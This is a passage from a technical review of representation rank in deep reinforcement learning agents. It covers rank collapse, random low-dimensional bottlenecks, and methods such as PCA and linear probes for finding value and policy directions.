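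They traced it to bootstrapping, in which a network learns from targets that include its own earlier value estimates. They argue that gradient descent fits the strong directions of a target faster than the weak ones, so each round of training shrinks the weak ones a little. The next round's targets come from the shrunken network, so the loss compounds. Suppose each round keeps 90% of a strong direction and 50% of a weak one, and the network only learns to copy its own estimates. After five rounds, 59% of the strong direction and 3% of the weak one remain.

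Real targets also contain rewards, which put back some of what each round removes. With the same percentages and an equal contribution from the rewards each round, the strong direction builds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 and the weak one to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … = 2, so the ratio between them levels off at 5. Kumar and colleagues' theorem for this setting, which treats the network as a simpler kind of model, therefore proves that rank generally trends downward, but not that it falls to any particular level. A second analysis, of networks without nonlinear units, predicts that rank drops when the value estimates are close to their final values, because the targets then nearly equal the network's own output.

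Their experiments ruled out several other causes. Rank still collapsed with four times as much data, with a freshly initialised network in every round, and when the network only evaluated a fixed policy. It didn't collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the actual returns from the recorded play. In online training, more updates per step of play made rank fall sooner and further.

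Kumar and colleagues also had direct evidence that the fall in rank was harmful. In a small grid world where they could compute the optimal action values, the best linear fit from the features to those values got worse as rank fell, and by the end of training the features could not predict the values at all. To push the singular values closer together, they then added a penalty equal to the square of the largest minus the square of the smallest. In offline training with 5% of the data, this improved the deep Q-network on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. In online training, it raised the median score of Rainbow, a stronger algorithm, by 20.6% but lowered that of the deep Q-network by 11.5%.

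### Does rank predict performance?

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether comparing agents' ranks can identify the best one without running them, as it should if low rank causes poor play. They used the same formula and the same δ. In a narrow set of runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, Atari agents with higher rank scored higher. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank played as well as the best in the narrow set, and some with high rank played badly.

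The type of unit explains much of the difference. In 256 configurations on two games, rank and score correlated strongly in networks with ReLU units but not in networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 without reliably improving play. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every observation always outputs zero, gets no gradient and so rarely recovers. If 400 of 512 units are dead in this way, the rank can't exceed 112. Gulcehre and colleagues found that high learning rates killed more units and that the number of dead units closely tracked the fall in rank.

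They also found that rank changes in phases during training. It first falls within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviours and few units are dead. It then rises and levels off as play improves. In some long offline runs, it falls again, often to 1, with many dead units and usually much worse play. A single measurement of low rank is therefore ambiguous. After 20 million updates, rank was low at the smallest learning rates because those agents had barely started to learn, and low at the largest because those agents had already broken down.

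Two of their results also show that bootstrapping isn't the whole explanation. Agents that only imitated recorded actions, with no value estimates, lost rank when the learning rate was high enough. In another experiment, one agent learned from the play of a second, frozen agent. Training on actual returns raised the learner's rank, but its play still got worse.

At ordinary settings, imitation agents kept a much higher rank than deep Q-networks but scored lower. The low-rank Q-networks also kept more of their score when Gulcehre and colleagues shifted or rescaled the screen image during play. Adding an auxiliary training objective with a large weight prevented rank collapse but made the agents play worse.

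### Measurements from 2026

Recent work on walking robots gives some of the most detailed dimension counts for current agents. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with PPO and computed the entropy-based rank of the actor's 256 features, using the observations of 4,096 robots at once. They compared plain networks with SimBa networks, which add normalization and shortcut connections between layers. The table gives the range of average ranks across five network sizes.

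| Robot and task | Actions | Plain networks | SimBa networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, flat ground | 12 | 35–49 | 61–75 |
| ANYmal-D, flat ground | 12 | 36–49 | 52–72 |
| ANYmal-D, rough ground | 12 | 55–62 | 49–73 |
| H1 (two-legged), flat ground | 19 | 34–45 | 60–73 |
| H1, rough ground | 19 | 42–47 | 26–43 |
| Spot, training for the real robot | 12 | 19–23 | 11–13 |

These agents use far fewer than 256 dimensions but, in most cases, several times more than their linear heads can read. Spot's head outputs 12 average motor commands, so it can read at most 12 dimensions. Which of the two designs has the higher rank depends on the task. SimBa networks have the higher rank on flat ground but the lower rank in the last row, although they followed speed commands slightly better there. The last row comes from one run per network size.

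The numbers also depend heavily on how the features are recorded. The smallest plain network, on the flat-ground Spot task after 2,000 rounds of training, averaged 35 dimensions in the main set of runs and 89 in a separate set. Tommaselli and colleagues describe the features in one place as the values before the last hidden layer's nonlinear function and in another as the values after it, which could explain a gap this large.

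Pooling states can hide differences between network designs. Tommaselli and colleagues also measured the rank of the policy's sensitivity matrix, which lists how much each motor command changes when each sensor reading changes slightly. Over all states, the rank was nearly the same for plain networks (9.85) and SimBa (9.77). When they separated moments with at most one foot on the ground from moments with three or four, SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher in the first group, while the difference for plain networks was 0.11. This finding depends on the units of the sensor readings, because the two designs no longer differed significantly when raw readings replaced standardized ones.

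Rank didn't track the quality of the walk either. Doubling PPO's passes over each batch of data raised the feature rank of a mid-sized SimBa network from 97 to 124 after about 1,000 rounds, while its gait reward stayed about the same (8.12 against 8.05). In the largest plain network, rank rose from 68 to 92 and reward fell from 8.45 to 7.35. In a single-run test, however, removing the shortcut connections from a larger SimBa network cut its rank from 79 to 6 and its reward from 361 to 256. A very low rank can accompany a much lower reward, even where moderate differences in rank are a poor guide to reward.

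Rank also falls sharply in critics. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 training runs on simulated robots. The critics were unusually wide, with 2,048 units per layer, and had no normalization. On HalfCheetah, with 16 updates per step, the critic's rank fell by a median of 69% from its peak, and 78% of its units became inactive. But rank was always highest before training began. Once learning had started, it fell by only 5%, and the agent's median return kept rising, from 25 to 426 by step 60,000. Most of this collapse therefore resembles the harmless early fall in Gulcehre and colleagues' agents. Measuring the fall from an untrained network's rank can make ordinary learning look like a failure.

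A fall in rank after learning has started is more worrying. Bu and colleagues studied two tasks in which some runs later failed because the value estimates exploded. They used this fall in rank, measured at step 15,000, to predict which runs would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.79 for one task and 0.94 for the other. Predictions based on the share of silent units were no better than chance. The fall in rank began at about the same time as the value estimates started growing, so it may be a symptom rather than the cause.

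Preventing the rank of an agent's features from falling sometimes goes with better performance. In *R2R2* (2026), rank collapsed in TD7, an actor-critic agent, when it made 20 updates per step on a humanoid running task. Training the features to be less redundant kept the rank higher and improved performance substantially. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Forcing a policy's visual features to match those of a separate 3D vision model reduced their rank. Adding a training term to counteract this raised the effective rank to 259 and the success rate to 78.6%. In both cases, the added objective may have improved the features in ways other than raising their rank.

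### Compact or collapsed?

A network can have low rank because it has learned a compact solution that leaves out what the task doesn't need, or because it has collapsed and lost distinctions that the task does need. Supervised learning provides good precedents for compact solutions. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), training on images sharply reduced a version of effective rank, and larger networks compressed more. Collapse is closely related to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things as training continues.

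Rank can't distinguish harmless losses of information from harmful ones, because it doesn't depend on which directions are lost. A Breakout agent's rank may fall by one whether it stops representing the score display, which won't affect its play, or the ball's horizontal position, which will make it miss the ball.

One test is to freeze the features and fit a new linear head to values that the network didn't produce, such as the returns that followed in recorded play. If the error stays low while rank falls, the lost directions weren't needed for those values. Kumar and colleagues' grid-world agents failed this test. Another test is to look for pairs of states that have nearly identical features but call for different actions. A collapsed network should have many more of these pairs than a compact one.

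These tests measure what the features contain now. Plasticity is the network's ability to keep learning, which one can measure by training the old network and a new one on the same fresh targets and comparing their progress. Bu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with resets. They reinitialised the HalfCheetah critic every 8,000 steps and compared six pairs of runs. At step 60,000, the median return was 1,229 with resets and 506 without. The collapsed critics could still learn, but new ones did much better. Resets can also help for reasons other than plasticity, such as removing the influence of early, unrepresentative data.

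*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer by freezing the features of agents trained to reach one goal in a maze and training new heads for other goals. Compact ReLU features transferred best to very similar goals, while larger feature vectors with few active units did better on less similar ones. Across 150 sets of features, those that transferred best had medium to high diversity, but not the maximum. A network that is compact for its own task can therefore transfer poorly to a different one.

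Nasir and colleagues point out that the dimension of an agent's features also rises when it learns to complete a task, so a low count may simply reflect a failure to learn. If play gets worse before rank falls, low rank can't have started the decline. Measuring rank and the number of dead units frequently from the start of training would distinguish these cases better than measuring rank only at the end.

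### Consequences for interpreting an agent

If an agent's features are compact, its leading directions are good candidates for labels. The information missing from the features also helps, because an agent whose features no longer record the scrolling background can't be reacting to it. Dead units make the agent easier to interpret, since a researcher can delete 400 silent features out of 512 without changing any output on the observations tested.

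A collapsed agent may be just as easy to describe, but its decisions depend on few directions because it treats different situations as the same. An accurate account of those directions would explain its mistakes, for example by showing that it gives the same values to a ball on the left and a ball on the right. But the account would be a poor guide to how a healthy agent of the same design plays, and further training or a reset could make it inaccurate.

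A high dimension count doesn't rule out a short explanation. A Spot policy's average motor commands depend on at most 12 directions, so someone who labelled its 40 leading components would label at least 28 more than that, and might still miss a low-variance direction that strongly affects the commands. It would make more sense to start with the directions the heads use, then check how the features vary along them in each kind of situation.

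## What happens when an agent is forced to work in few dimensions?

A trained agent may spread its features over 40 directions only because it isn't limited to fewer. Researchers can find out how many it needs by passing fewer numbers to the heads and seeing at what point the agent stops learning well. Todorov and Sabatelli did this on 15 single tasks and on ten tasks that one agent learned together.

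Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris had already trained a narrow hidden layer together with the policy in *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023). They used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. Todorov and Sabatelli instead leave their narrow layer untrained.

### A fixed random projection

The feature vector *z* has *D* numbers, with *D* between 128 and 512 in most of the experiments. Before training, the researchers fill a *D* × *k* matrix with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, then use QR decomposition to turn its columns into perpendicular unit vectors. The resulting matrix *B* satisfies *BᵀB* = *I* and stays fixed, and the heads receive only the *k* numbers *h* = *Bᵀz*. Training adjusts the encoder and the heads with the agent's usual algorithm and no additional loss term. In an actor-critic agent, both heads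 receive the same *h*, so the policy and the value both depend on the same *k* numbers.

A random B is chosen independently of the task, and adding it after training would ruin most agents' performance. Suppose an agent's value depends on a single direction in a 256-dimensional feature space. A random 18-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only 18/256 (7%) of that direction's squared length. An agent trained with B in place can do well only because its encoder learns to put the information the heads use into the subspace that B preserves.

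### Why a random subspace can be enough

Todorov and Sabatelli's proof that a fixed bottleneck need not harm an agent relies on an assumption called linear realizability. It states that the optimal value is a linear function of some features φ(s), which earlier layers of the encoder compute:

V*(s) = Θ*φ(s)

Θ* is a matrix with one row for each output and D columns. Its rank, *r*, is the number of independent combinations of features that the outputs depend on. The features can be any nonlinear function of the observation.

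The first part of their proposition is about what the network can represent. If *k* is at least *r*, some setting of the encoder and the heads reproduces V* exactly, whatever B is. The proof constructs this setting:

1. A matrix of rank *r* factors into two thinner ones, Θ* = LR. R reduces the features to *r* numbers, and L turns those numbers into the outputs.
2. If *k* is larger than *r*, rows of zeros extend R to a matrix A* with *k* rows, and columns of zeros extend L to match.
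3. The encoder's last layer, W, which computes z = Wφ(s), takes the value W* = BA*.
4. The heads then receive BᵀW*φ(s) = BᵀBA*φ(s) = A*φ(s). This contains the *r* numbers they need, and L turns them into V*(s).

In the third step, the last layer writes the required numbers in exactly the directions that B reads. Any other set of orthonormal directions would work equally well.

The second part of the proposition is about training. Let A = BᵀW, so that h = Aφ(s). The loss depends on W only through A, and G stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to A. A small change dW in the last layer changes A by BᵀdW, so the gradient with respect to W is BG. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

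W_new = W − ηBG

Multiplying both sides by Bᵀ gives the corresponding step for A:

A_new = A − η(BᵀB)G

If the columns of B are orthonormal, BᵀB is the identity, so A changes exactly as it would if the agent had no B and trained a layer with *k* outputs. For any other fixed B, BᵀB distorts the step. If BᵀB were diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, one coordinate of *h* would learn 16 times as fast as the other.

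The equivalence holds for plain gradient descent. At least the Meta-World agents used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, so the equivalence is only approximate for them. The proposition also compares the bottleneck with a trained layer of the same width, not with the original wide agent, so it does not rule out that an agent with a narrow layer learns more slowly or settles on a worse policy.

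To illustrate why orthonormal columns matter, Todorov and Sabatelli trained PPO on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, with *k* = 8. The agent learned reliably with an orthonormal B. With a fixed B of standard Gaussian numbers, the feature vectors exploded in size and performance was worse. But the two matrices also differ in scale. If the Gaussian numbers have a variance of 1 and D is 256, BᵀB is roughly 256 times the identity, and plain gradient descent would change A by about 170 to 350 times the intended amount, depending on the direction. Dividing the Gaussian B by 16 would reduce this to about 0.7 to 1.4 times, although its columns would still not be exactly orthogonal. The experiment therefore shows that a badly scaled projection does harm, but not that exact orthogonality is necessary.

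### How wide the bottleneck had to be

Todorov and Sabatelli made ten training runs with different random seeds for each configuration. All agents used the settings that worked best for the agent without a bottleneck, which if anything favours that agent. Results were reported as the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. This measure can hide instability, because two of the ten runs could collapse with little effect on it.

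The smallest tasks were CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-part pendulum. Both are Classic Control tasks, and the agents were deep Q-networks (DQN). On these tasks, agents limited to two dimensions matched the ordinary agent. With one dimension they did clearly worse or failed, and more than two brought no improvement. PPO agents played MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, and needed one to three dimensions depending on the game.

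The CartPole result is expected, given that the agent has two actions. Suppose the values of pushing left and right are (9, 8) when the pole leans left, (10, 10) when it is upright and (8, 9) when it leans right. A linear head can only map a single number to points on a straight line, and these three points don't lie on one. A bottleneck of two is much narrower than 128 features, but it can still produce any pair of values because it is as wide as the agent's output.

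Larger tasks give more varied results. The Atari agents learned with PQN, a variant of the deep Q-network that learns from many copies of a game at once, here 128. The robot tasks were versions of MuJoCo tasks in Brax, another physics simulator, and the agents learned them with PPO. For each task, the table gives one width at which the agent did worse than the ordinary agent and one at which it did equally well.

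| Task | Too narrow | Wide enough | Encoder features | Actions or motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 1 | 2 | 512 | 18 |
| Battle Zone | 4 | 8 | 512 | 18 |
| Name This Game | 8 | 64 | 512 | 6 |
| Phoenix | 8 | 128 | 512 | 8 |
| Q*bert | 8 | 128 | 512 | 6 |
| Reacher | 2 | 6 | 256 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 14 | 256 | 6 |
| Pusher | 2 | 16 | 256 | 7 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 18 | 256 | 17 |

The exact threshold lies between the two widths, which for Q*bert means anywhere from 9 to 128. Todorov and Sabatelli describe the thresholds as small compared with the encoder. This is fair for Battle Zone, where 8 numbers replaced 512, but 128 is a quarter of the encoder's width. Without any bottleneck, Kumar and colleagues' offline Atari agents often ended with a rank between 20 and 100 for 512 features, so a limit of 128 might hardly restrict such an agent.

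Beyond the threshold, performance levelled off and did not differ significantly from the ordinary agent's. In Reacher, bottlenecks of moderate width did slightly better than no bottleneck. In some other tasks, the plateau was near the lower end of the ordinary agent's confidence interval, so ten runs are too few to rule out a small drop in performance.

In all the Atari agents, a normalization step after the projection subtracts the average of the *k* numbers from each and divides by their standard deviation. With *k* = 1, subtracting the average always leaves zero, so the head receives the same input on every screen and the agent cannot learn to respond to the game. With *k* = 2, both (3, 1) and (0.5, 0.2) become (1, −1), and any pair whose second number is larger becomes (−1, 1). Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the head's input shows only which of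 the two numbers is larger. The head can then produce only two sets of action values, so the agent in effect chooses between two actions. If such an agent matches the ordinary one on Double Dunk, a basketball game, either the game rewards a very simple strategy or the ordinary agent hasn't learned much more than that.

### Plots of Acrobot and Freeway

When the bottleneck has two dimensions, every situation becomes a point on a plane and can be plotted without further dimensionality reduction. Todorov and Sabatelli plotted the points that trained agents visited in Acrobot and in the MinAtar version of Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road. They coloured the same points by the agent's value estimate and by its action, and coloured the path of a single episode by time.

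In both tasks, the points lie along a thin curved band, and the value estimate changes smoothly along it. Each action occupies a recognizable region, though the regions partly overlap. An Acrobot episode moves fairly steadily from the low-value end to the high-value end, while a Freeway episode repeatedly returns to the same parts as the agent waits, positions itself and crosses.

Some of this follows from the agents' design and the reward. The value head's only input is the two plotted numbers, and its output is a continuous function of them, so neighbouring points have similar colours unless the function is very steep. The steady progress in Acrobot reflects the reward, which is −1 for each step until the pendulum reaches its target height. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of about −63, and a state 10 steps away has a value of about −10. Any agent with accurate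 values would therefore move from low to high value in a successful episode.

The thinness of the band is more informative, because the design doesn't force the points to avoid most of the plane. Todorov and Sabatelli also trained agents with *k* = 3 and found that the points stayed close to a two-dimensional surface. The variation in the remaining direction was small and had little relation to the value estimate. Because these agents could have used a third dimension but barely did, they are better evidence of low-dimensional structure than the success of a bottleneck that forces it.

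The second dimension probably separates states that are equally good but call for different actions, though this is only an interpretation of the plots. Two Acrobot states can be the same number of steps from the goal while one needs a push to the left and the other a push to the right. A single number that records only progress would be the same for both.

### More dimensions than the theory requires

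Todorov and Sabatelli treat the thresholds as a test of linear realizability. They argue that small bottlenecks would necessarily reduce performance if the optimal value did not have an approximately low-rank linear form in the learned features. They add that nobody can verify this assumption directly and that other explanations are possible.

The rank in the assumption is a poor predictor of the thresholds, however. Θ* has one row per output, so its rank *r* cannot exceed the number of outputs. The state value is a single output, so *r* is at most 1 in every task, from CartPole to Humanoid. A Q-network for Q*bert has six outputs, so *r* is at most 6. The assumption is also easy to satisfy if the encoder is flexible enough, because one of its features could be the optimal value, and the low rank then follows from the number of outputs regardless of the task.

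Yet Q*bert agents did worse with eight numbers, although six should be enough even without linear realizability. A trained Q*bert agent with a linear head and no bottleneck uses at most six directions of its 512 features, so six numbers could replace those features without changing its play. Since eight numbers are enough for a trained agent but too few for an agent that has to learn through them, the thresholds for Q*bert and Name This Game must largely reflect what agents need while learning.

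A narrow bottleneck could make learning harder for at least two reasons. When the training targets change, a head with 512 inputs can fit the new targets by reweighting existing features, while a head with eight inputs depends on the encoder to change. The agent also has to represent a long series of imperfect value functions before it reaches a good one, and these may need different directions.

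The normalization step in the Atari agents also removes information. It fixes the average and spread of the *k* numbers, so only *k* − 2 of them can vary freely. For *k* = 8, that leaves six, which matches the number of action values in Q*bert but is fewer than the eight in Phoenix, so the normalization could explain part of the failure on Phoenix.

One could test whether representation or learning limits an agent with an eight-number bottleneck by first training a wide Q*bert agent, then training the narrow agent to copy the wide agent's action values. If the narrow agent played well, eight numbers would be enough to represent good play, and the problem would be in reinforcement learning. If it played badly, the encoder would be unable to compute the required numbers, or the normalization would be interfering.

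The proposition concerns only the value, but the PPO agents' thresholds also depend on how many dimensions the policy needs, because both heads take the same *k* numbers as input. Todorov and Sabatelli conclude that value representations compress to very few dimensions, and in these agents the value may well need fewer than the threshold, with the policy accounting for the rest. Applying the bottleneck only to the critic, while giving the actor all the features, would show how many dimensions the value needs.

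### Comparing thresholds with actions and motors

In Atari, the games with the most actions recovered with the narrowest bottlenecks. Battle Zone has 18 actions, the most an Atari game can have, and needed at most eight numbers. Phoenix, Q*bert and Name This Game have only six or eight actions but needed more than eight numbers. Battle Zone's action values can therefore lie close to a space with fewer dimensions than there are actions. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that tables of Atari action values often have a low approximate rank, and it is one of the few results here that the number of outputs does not explain. The default action counts come from documentation such as the Farama Foundation's *Qbert*, *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*.

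For the robots, the policy head outputs one average command per motor, and the value head adds one more output. Reacher therefore has 3 outputs, HalfCheetah 7, Pusher 8 and Humanoid 18, since Humanoid has 17 motors according to the Farama Foundation. In the table, every width that was too narrow is below the robot's number of outputs, and every width that was wide enough is at or above it. These results are compatible with each robot needing about as many dimensions as it has outputs. That many dimensions would still be far below 256, but it would not show that walking or reaching is simpler than the number of motors suggests.

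The widths are also similar to theoretical limits on the number of dimensions occupied by the states a robot can reach. In 2025, Tiwari and colleagues proved an upper limit of 2*d* + 1 for a robot with *d* motors. This is 5 for Reacher, 13 for HalfCheetah and 15 for Pusher, and the widths that sufficed were one higher, at 6, 14 and 16. For Humanoid, the limit is 35 and a width of 18 was enough. In 2023, they had proved a limit of *d* + 1 under different conditions, which is exactly 18 for Humanoid but only 3, 7 and 8 for the others.

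These matches may be coincidental. With two formulas and four robots, some agreement is likely, and the true threshold for Pusher could be anywhere from 3 to 16. The theorems are also about the dimension of a possibly curved manifold of states, while *k* is the dimension of a flat subspace of features, which can be larger than the manifold's dimension. Testing every width from 1 to 40 on robots with different numbers of motors would show which quantity the threshold follows, if any.

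### Fixed and trained projections

In Todorov and Sabatelli's experiments, training B along with the encoder did not reliably improve on keeping B fixed. They compared the two options on Humanoid and on Phoenix, a shooting game, each with a small and a large bottleneck. On Humanoid, the trained projection gave slightly higher returns at the small width and similar returns at the large one. On Phoenix, the trained projection became unstable at the large width and performance could collapse entirely, while the fixed projection worked at both widths.

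The equation for A suggests one reason why training B could be risky. If B changes too, a small step of plain gradient descent changes A by approximately

−η(BᵀB G + G WᵀW)

The additional term makes larger changes along the feature directions that W already weights heavily. Strong directions can then grow faster than weak ones, until *h* varies along only a few directions. This is consistent with the Phoenix runs, in which the effective rank fell sharply as performance collapsed, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

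Todorov and Sabatelli also report that agents with fixed projections have a higher effective rank, which they computed as the threshold rank (δ = 0.01) divided by the number of available dimensions. An agent that uses 16 dimensions of an 18-dimensional bottleneck scores 0.89, while one that uses 50 of 256 features scores only 0.20, although it uses about three times as many dimensions. A higher score therefore means that an agent uses a larger share of its available dimensions, not that its features are richer than an ordinary agent's. The ordinary agents learned successfully with comparatively low scores, so Todorov and Sabatelli warn against treating a low effective rank as a sign of failure.

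On Humanoid with *k* = 18, QR decomposition and two other ways of making the columns of B orthonormal gave nearly the same learning curves. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since all three turn a random Gaussian matrix into random orthonormal directions.

### Wider encoders and several tasks at once

If the task determines how many dimensions an agent needs, a wider encoder should not raise that number. Todorov and Sabatelli tested this on Humanoid by fixing *k* at 8 and varying the width of the encoder's last layer. The learning curves largely overlapped, and the widest encoders, such as one with 1,024 features, did slightly worse. Todorov and Sabatelli conclude that the smallest sufficient dimension depends far more on the environment than on encoder width.

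Testing a single value of *k* cannot show whether the threshold depends on the encoder. The threshold for Humanoid lies between 6 and 18, so a bottleneck of 8 may well be too narrow. If it is, it would hold back every agent by about the same amount, and the curves would overlap whether or not the threshold changed with the encoder. In this experiment, more features did not compensate for a narrow bottleneck. Finding out whether the threshold changes would require testing a range of values of *k* for each encoder, preferably on more than one task.

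The multi-task experiment used Meta-World MT10, in which one agent controls a simulated robot arm in ten tasks. A PPO agent with a fixed bottleneck of *k* = 24 did modestly better than one without a bottleneck. Todorov and Sabatelli regard the improvement as a secondary effect, similar to how other constraints on a network can help by reducing interference between tasks. They report only one width, so the result shows that 24 numbers are enough for ten tasks but not how many are necessary. If the tasks shared no directions, they would have an average of at most 2.4 each, so they probably share some.

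### From a bottlenecked agent to an ordinary one

A bottleneck makes an agent easier to explain because everything its heads take from the observation passes through *k* known numbers. For Battle Zone, there are eight numbers instead of 512. An account of these numbers covers everything the heads take from the observation, but it would still need to explain how the encoder computes them.

An explanation of an agent forced to work in few dimensions would not automatically apply to an ordinary agent that plays the same game equally well, because two agents can reach the same total reward with different strategies based on different information.

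A direct test would be to take an agent trained without a limit on dimensions, project its features onto a few directions, pass the result to its existing heads without retraining, and measure how well it still plays. If the agent still played well with eight directions, its decisions would depend mainly on those eight. The result would vary greatly with the choice of directions.

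## How are the directions that carry value and policy found?

To test whether a trained agent depends on eight directions in a 512-dimensional space, a researcher first has to choose the eight. There are six main methods for doing this. One needs only the network's weights, while the others need recorded activations, in some cases paired with labels or with a description of behaviour. Different methods can give quite different directions for the same agent.

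### Weights of a linear head

For a linear value head, V = w·z + b, the researcher can copy the direction *w* out of the network. For a policy head with four actions, the weights form a table with one row per action. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the researcher subtracts the average row from each row and applies the singular value decomposition to the result. This gives at most three orthogonal directions, ordered by how much a step along each one changes the scores. In agents like those of Todorov and Sabatelli, where the heads receive h = Bᵀz, the direction for a linear value head is Bw.

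These directions are exact for the layer that feeds the head, but the weights don't show which directions vary during play. A feature with a weight of 50 that equals 0.2 on every screen adds 10 to every value but explains none of the differences in value between screens. If w is the vector of value weights and C is the covariance matrix of the recorded features, the variance of the value is wᵀCw, which accounts for both the weights and the variation.

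A head with hidden layers has no single *w*. Researchers can instead compute the gradient of the value with respect to *z* for thousands of observations and apply the singular value decomposition to the gradients. The value is most sensitive to changes along the leading directions, although each gradient is accurate only for tiny changes around its own observation.

Earlier layers are harder to read this way. In language models, the logit lens multiplies an intermediate layer's output by the output matrix, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites it as evidence that these layers already resemble predictions of the next word. The technique can work because every layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds its results to one shared vector (Sawant and Krejčí, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). The Breakout network has no shared vector,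 and the layer below its features is larger than the feature layer, so the heads' weights have the wrong dimensions to be applied there.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs activations but no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its use on neural networks to Elman (1991), who followed the hidden states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

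The principal component with the most variance can be irrelevant to the output, as with the scrolling background in Breakout. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of zero, z₁ has a variance of 100, z₂ has a variance of 1, and the value is V = 3z₂. The first component is z₁, which holds 100/101, or 99%, of the variance in the features. The variance of V is 3² × 1 = 9, and all of it comes from z₂. The best linear fit of V to the first component therefore predicts the same value for every state and explains none of the variance in V (R² = 0).

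Dividing each feature by its standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because every direction in the plane then has the same variance and PCA can't single out z₂.

The first component can also look relevant even when the head doesn't use it. If z₁ and z₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the first component would predict about 81% of the value's variance, even though z₁ has a weight of zero.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found that a low-variance component was important to the performance of an agent trained with PPO. The agent was recurrent, so its hidden state carried over from one step to the next. It had to stop in a reward zone on a track, and it observed its speed but not its position. On half the trials, it also got no signal marking the zone. The first two components traced a loop that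 followed the agent's location. The sixth accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, yet clamping it cut performance on the unmarked trials by 93%. An analysis that kept only enough leading components to explain 90% or 95% of the variance could easily have dropped it.

### Waves and loops from smooth data

PCA can also produce orderly patterns from data whose only structure is that neighbouring points are similar. One case is the random walk that looks much like the training paths of Tang and colleagues' agents. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out its mathematics in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. The walk adds an independent random step at each time, in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. The argument runs as follows:

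1. In so many dimensions, independent steps are almost exactly perpendicular. The inner product of the positions at times *s* and *t* therefore depends only on the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of *s* and *t*.
2. The table of inner products between all pairs of times is then nearly the same for every such walk, apart from scale.
3. With the average position subtracted, the eigenvectors of this table approach cosine waves. Over *n* steps, the walk's position along component *k* follows cos(πkt/n).
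4. Component *k* holds a share of the variance close to 6/(π²k²). After the first component's 61%, the second holds 15% and the third 7%.

Plotting the first component against the second gives a smooth arch, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched these curves.

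Their paper is about network parameters during training, but an agent's activations also change gradually as a game proceeds. The exact shares of variance don't carry over, since a long recording of 512 features has more time steps than dimensions. Activations also tend to return to typical values, which spreads the variance more evenly over the leading components. A fair comparison would use random data that are as smooth as the agent's activations.

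In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smooth or slightly shifted signals, not just random walks, commonly give wave-like components. They also show that very different data can have the same principal components, using a plain cloud of points, a mixture of clusters and the outline of a dinosaur.

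Small delays can make a single quantity look like a loop. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) considers units that all follow one signal s(t), each with its own strength *a* and a small time shift τ. A unit's activity is then

a·s(t + τ) ≈ a·s(t) + aτ·s′(t)

The second term adds a component that resembles the signal's rate of change. If the signal rises and falls once, plotting it against its rate of change gives a closed loop. If an agent's units respond to the same event with different delays, their activity could therefore form a loop without representing anything circular.

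According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom waves have a different frequency in each component, and the lower frequencies hold more variance. This pattern is a reason to suspect an artefact, though a real process might produce it too.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games, and let each agent keep its hidden state when it returned to the start. PCA plots of the hidden states showed closed loops. To check that the projection had not created the loops, the researchers measured the distance between the start and end of a cycle in the full hidden space, and it was around 0.00001. They also started the agent from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly replayed one episode's observations. Many of these states settled into stable loops, but most such loops produced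 the wrong actions, so repeated input alone can create a loop that has no role in the agent's play. They kept only the loops that gave the right action at every step.

### Linear probes

To fit a linear probe, the researcher chooses a quantity *y*, such as the return, the next action or the goal's position, and fits a direction *w* that predicts it. For a numerical target, the probe minimises the sum of (w·z + b − y)² over the recorded observations. For a target with several classes, it computes one score w·z per class, and training raises the correct class's score. This gives a direction for each class and a measure of accuracy. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the same procedure for the layers of π₀.₅, a robot policy that acts on images and instructions. Value probes in language-model agents also work this way.

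A probe on the layer that feeds a linear value head will predict the critic's output perfectly, because that output is by design a linear function of the layer's features. The result is informative only if the probe uses an earlier layer or predicts the return the agent went on to receive.

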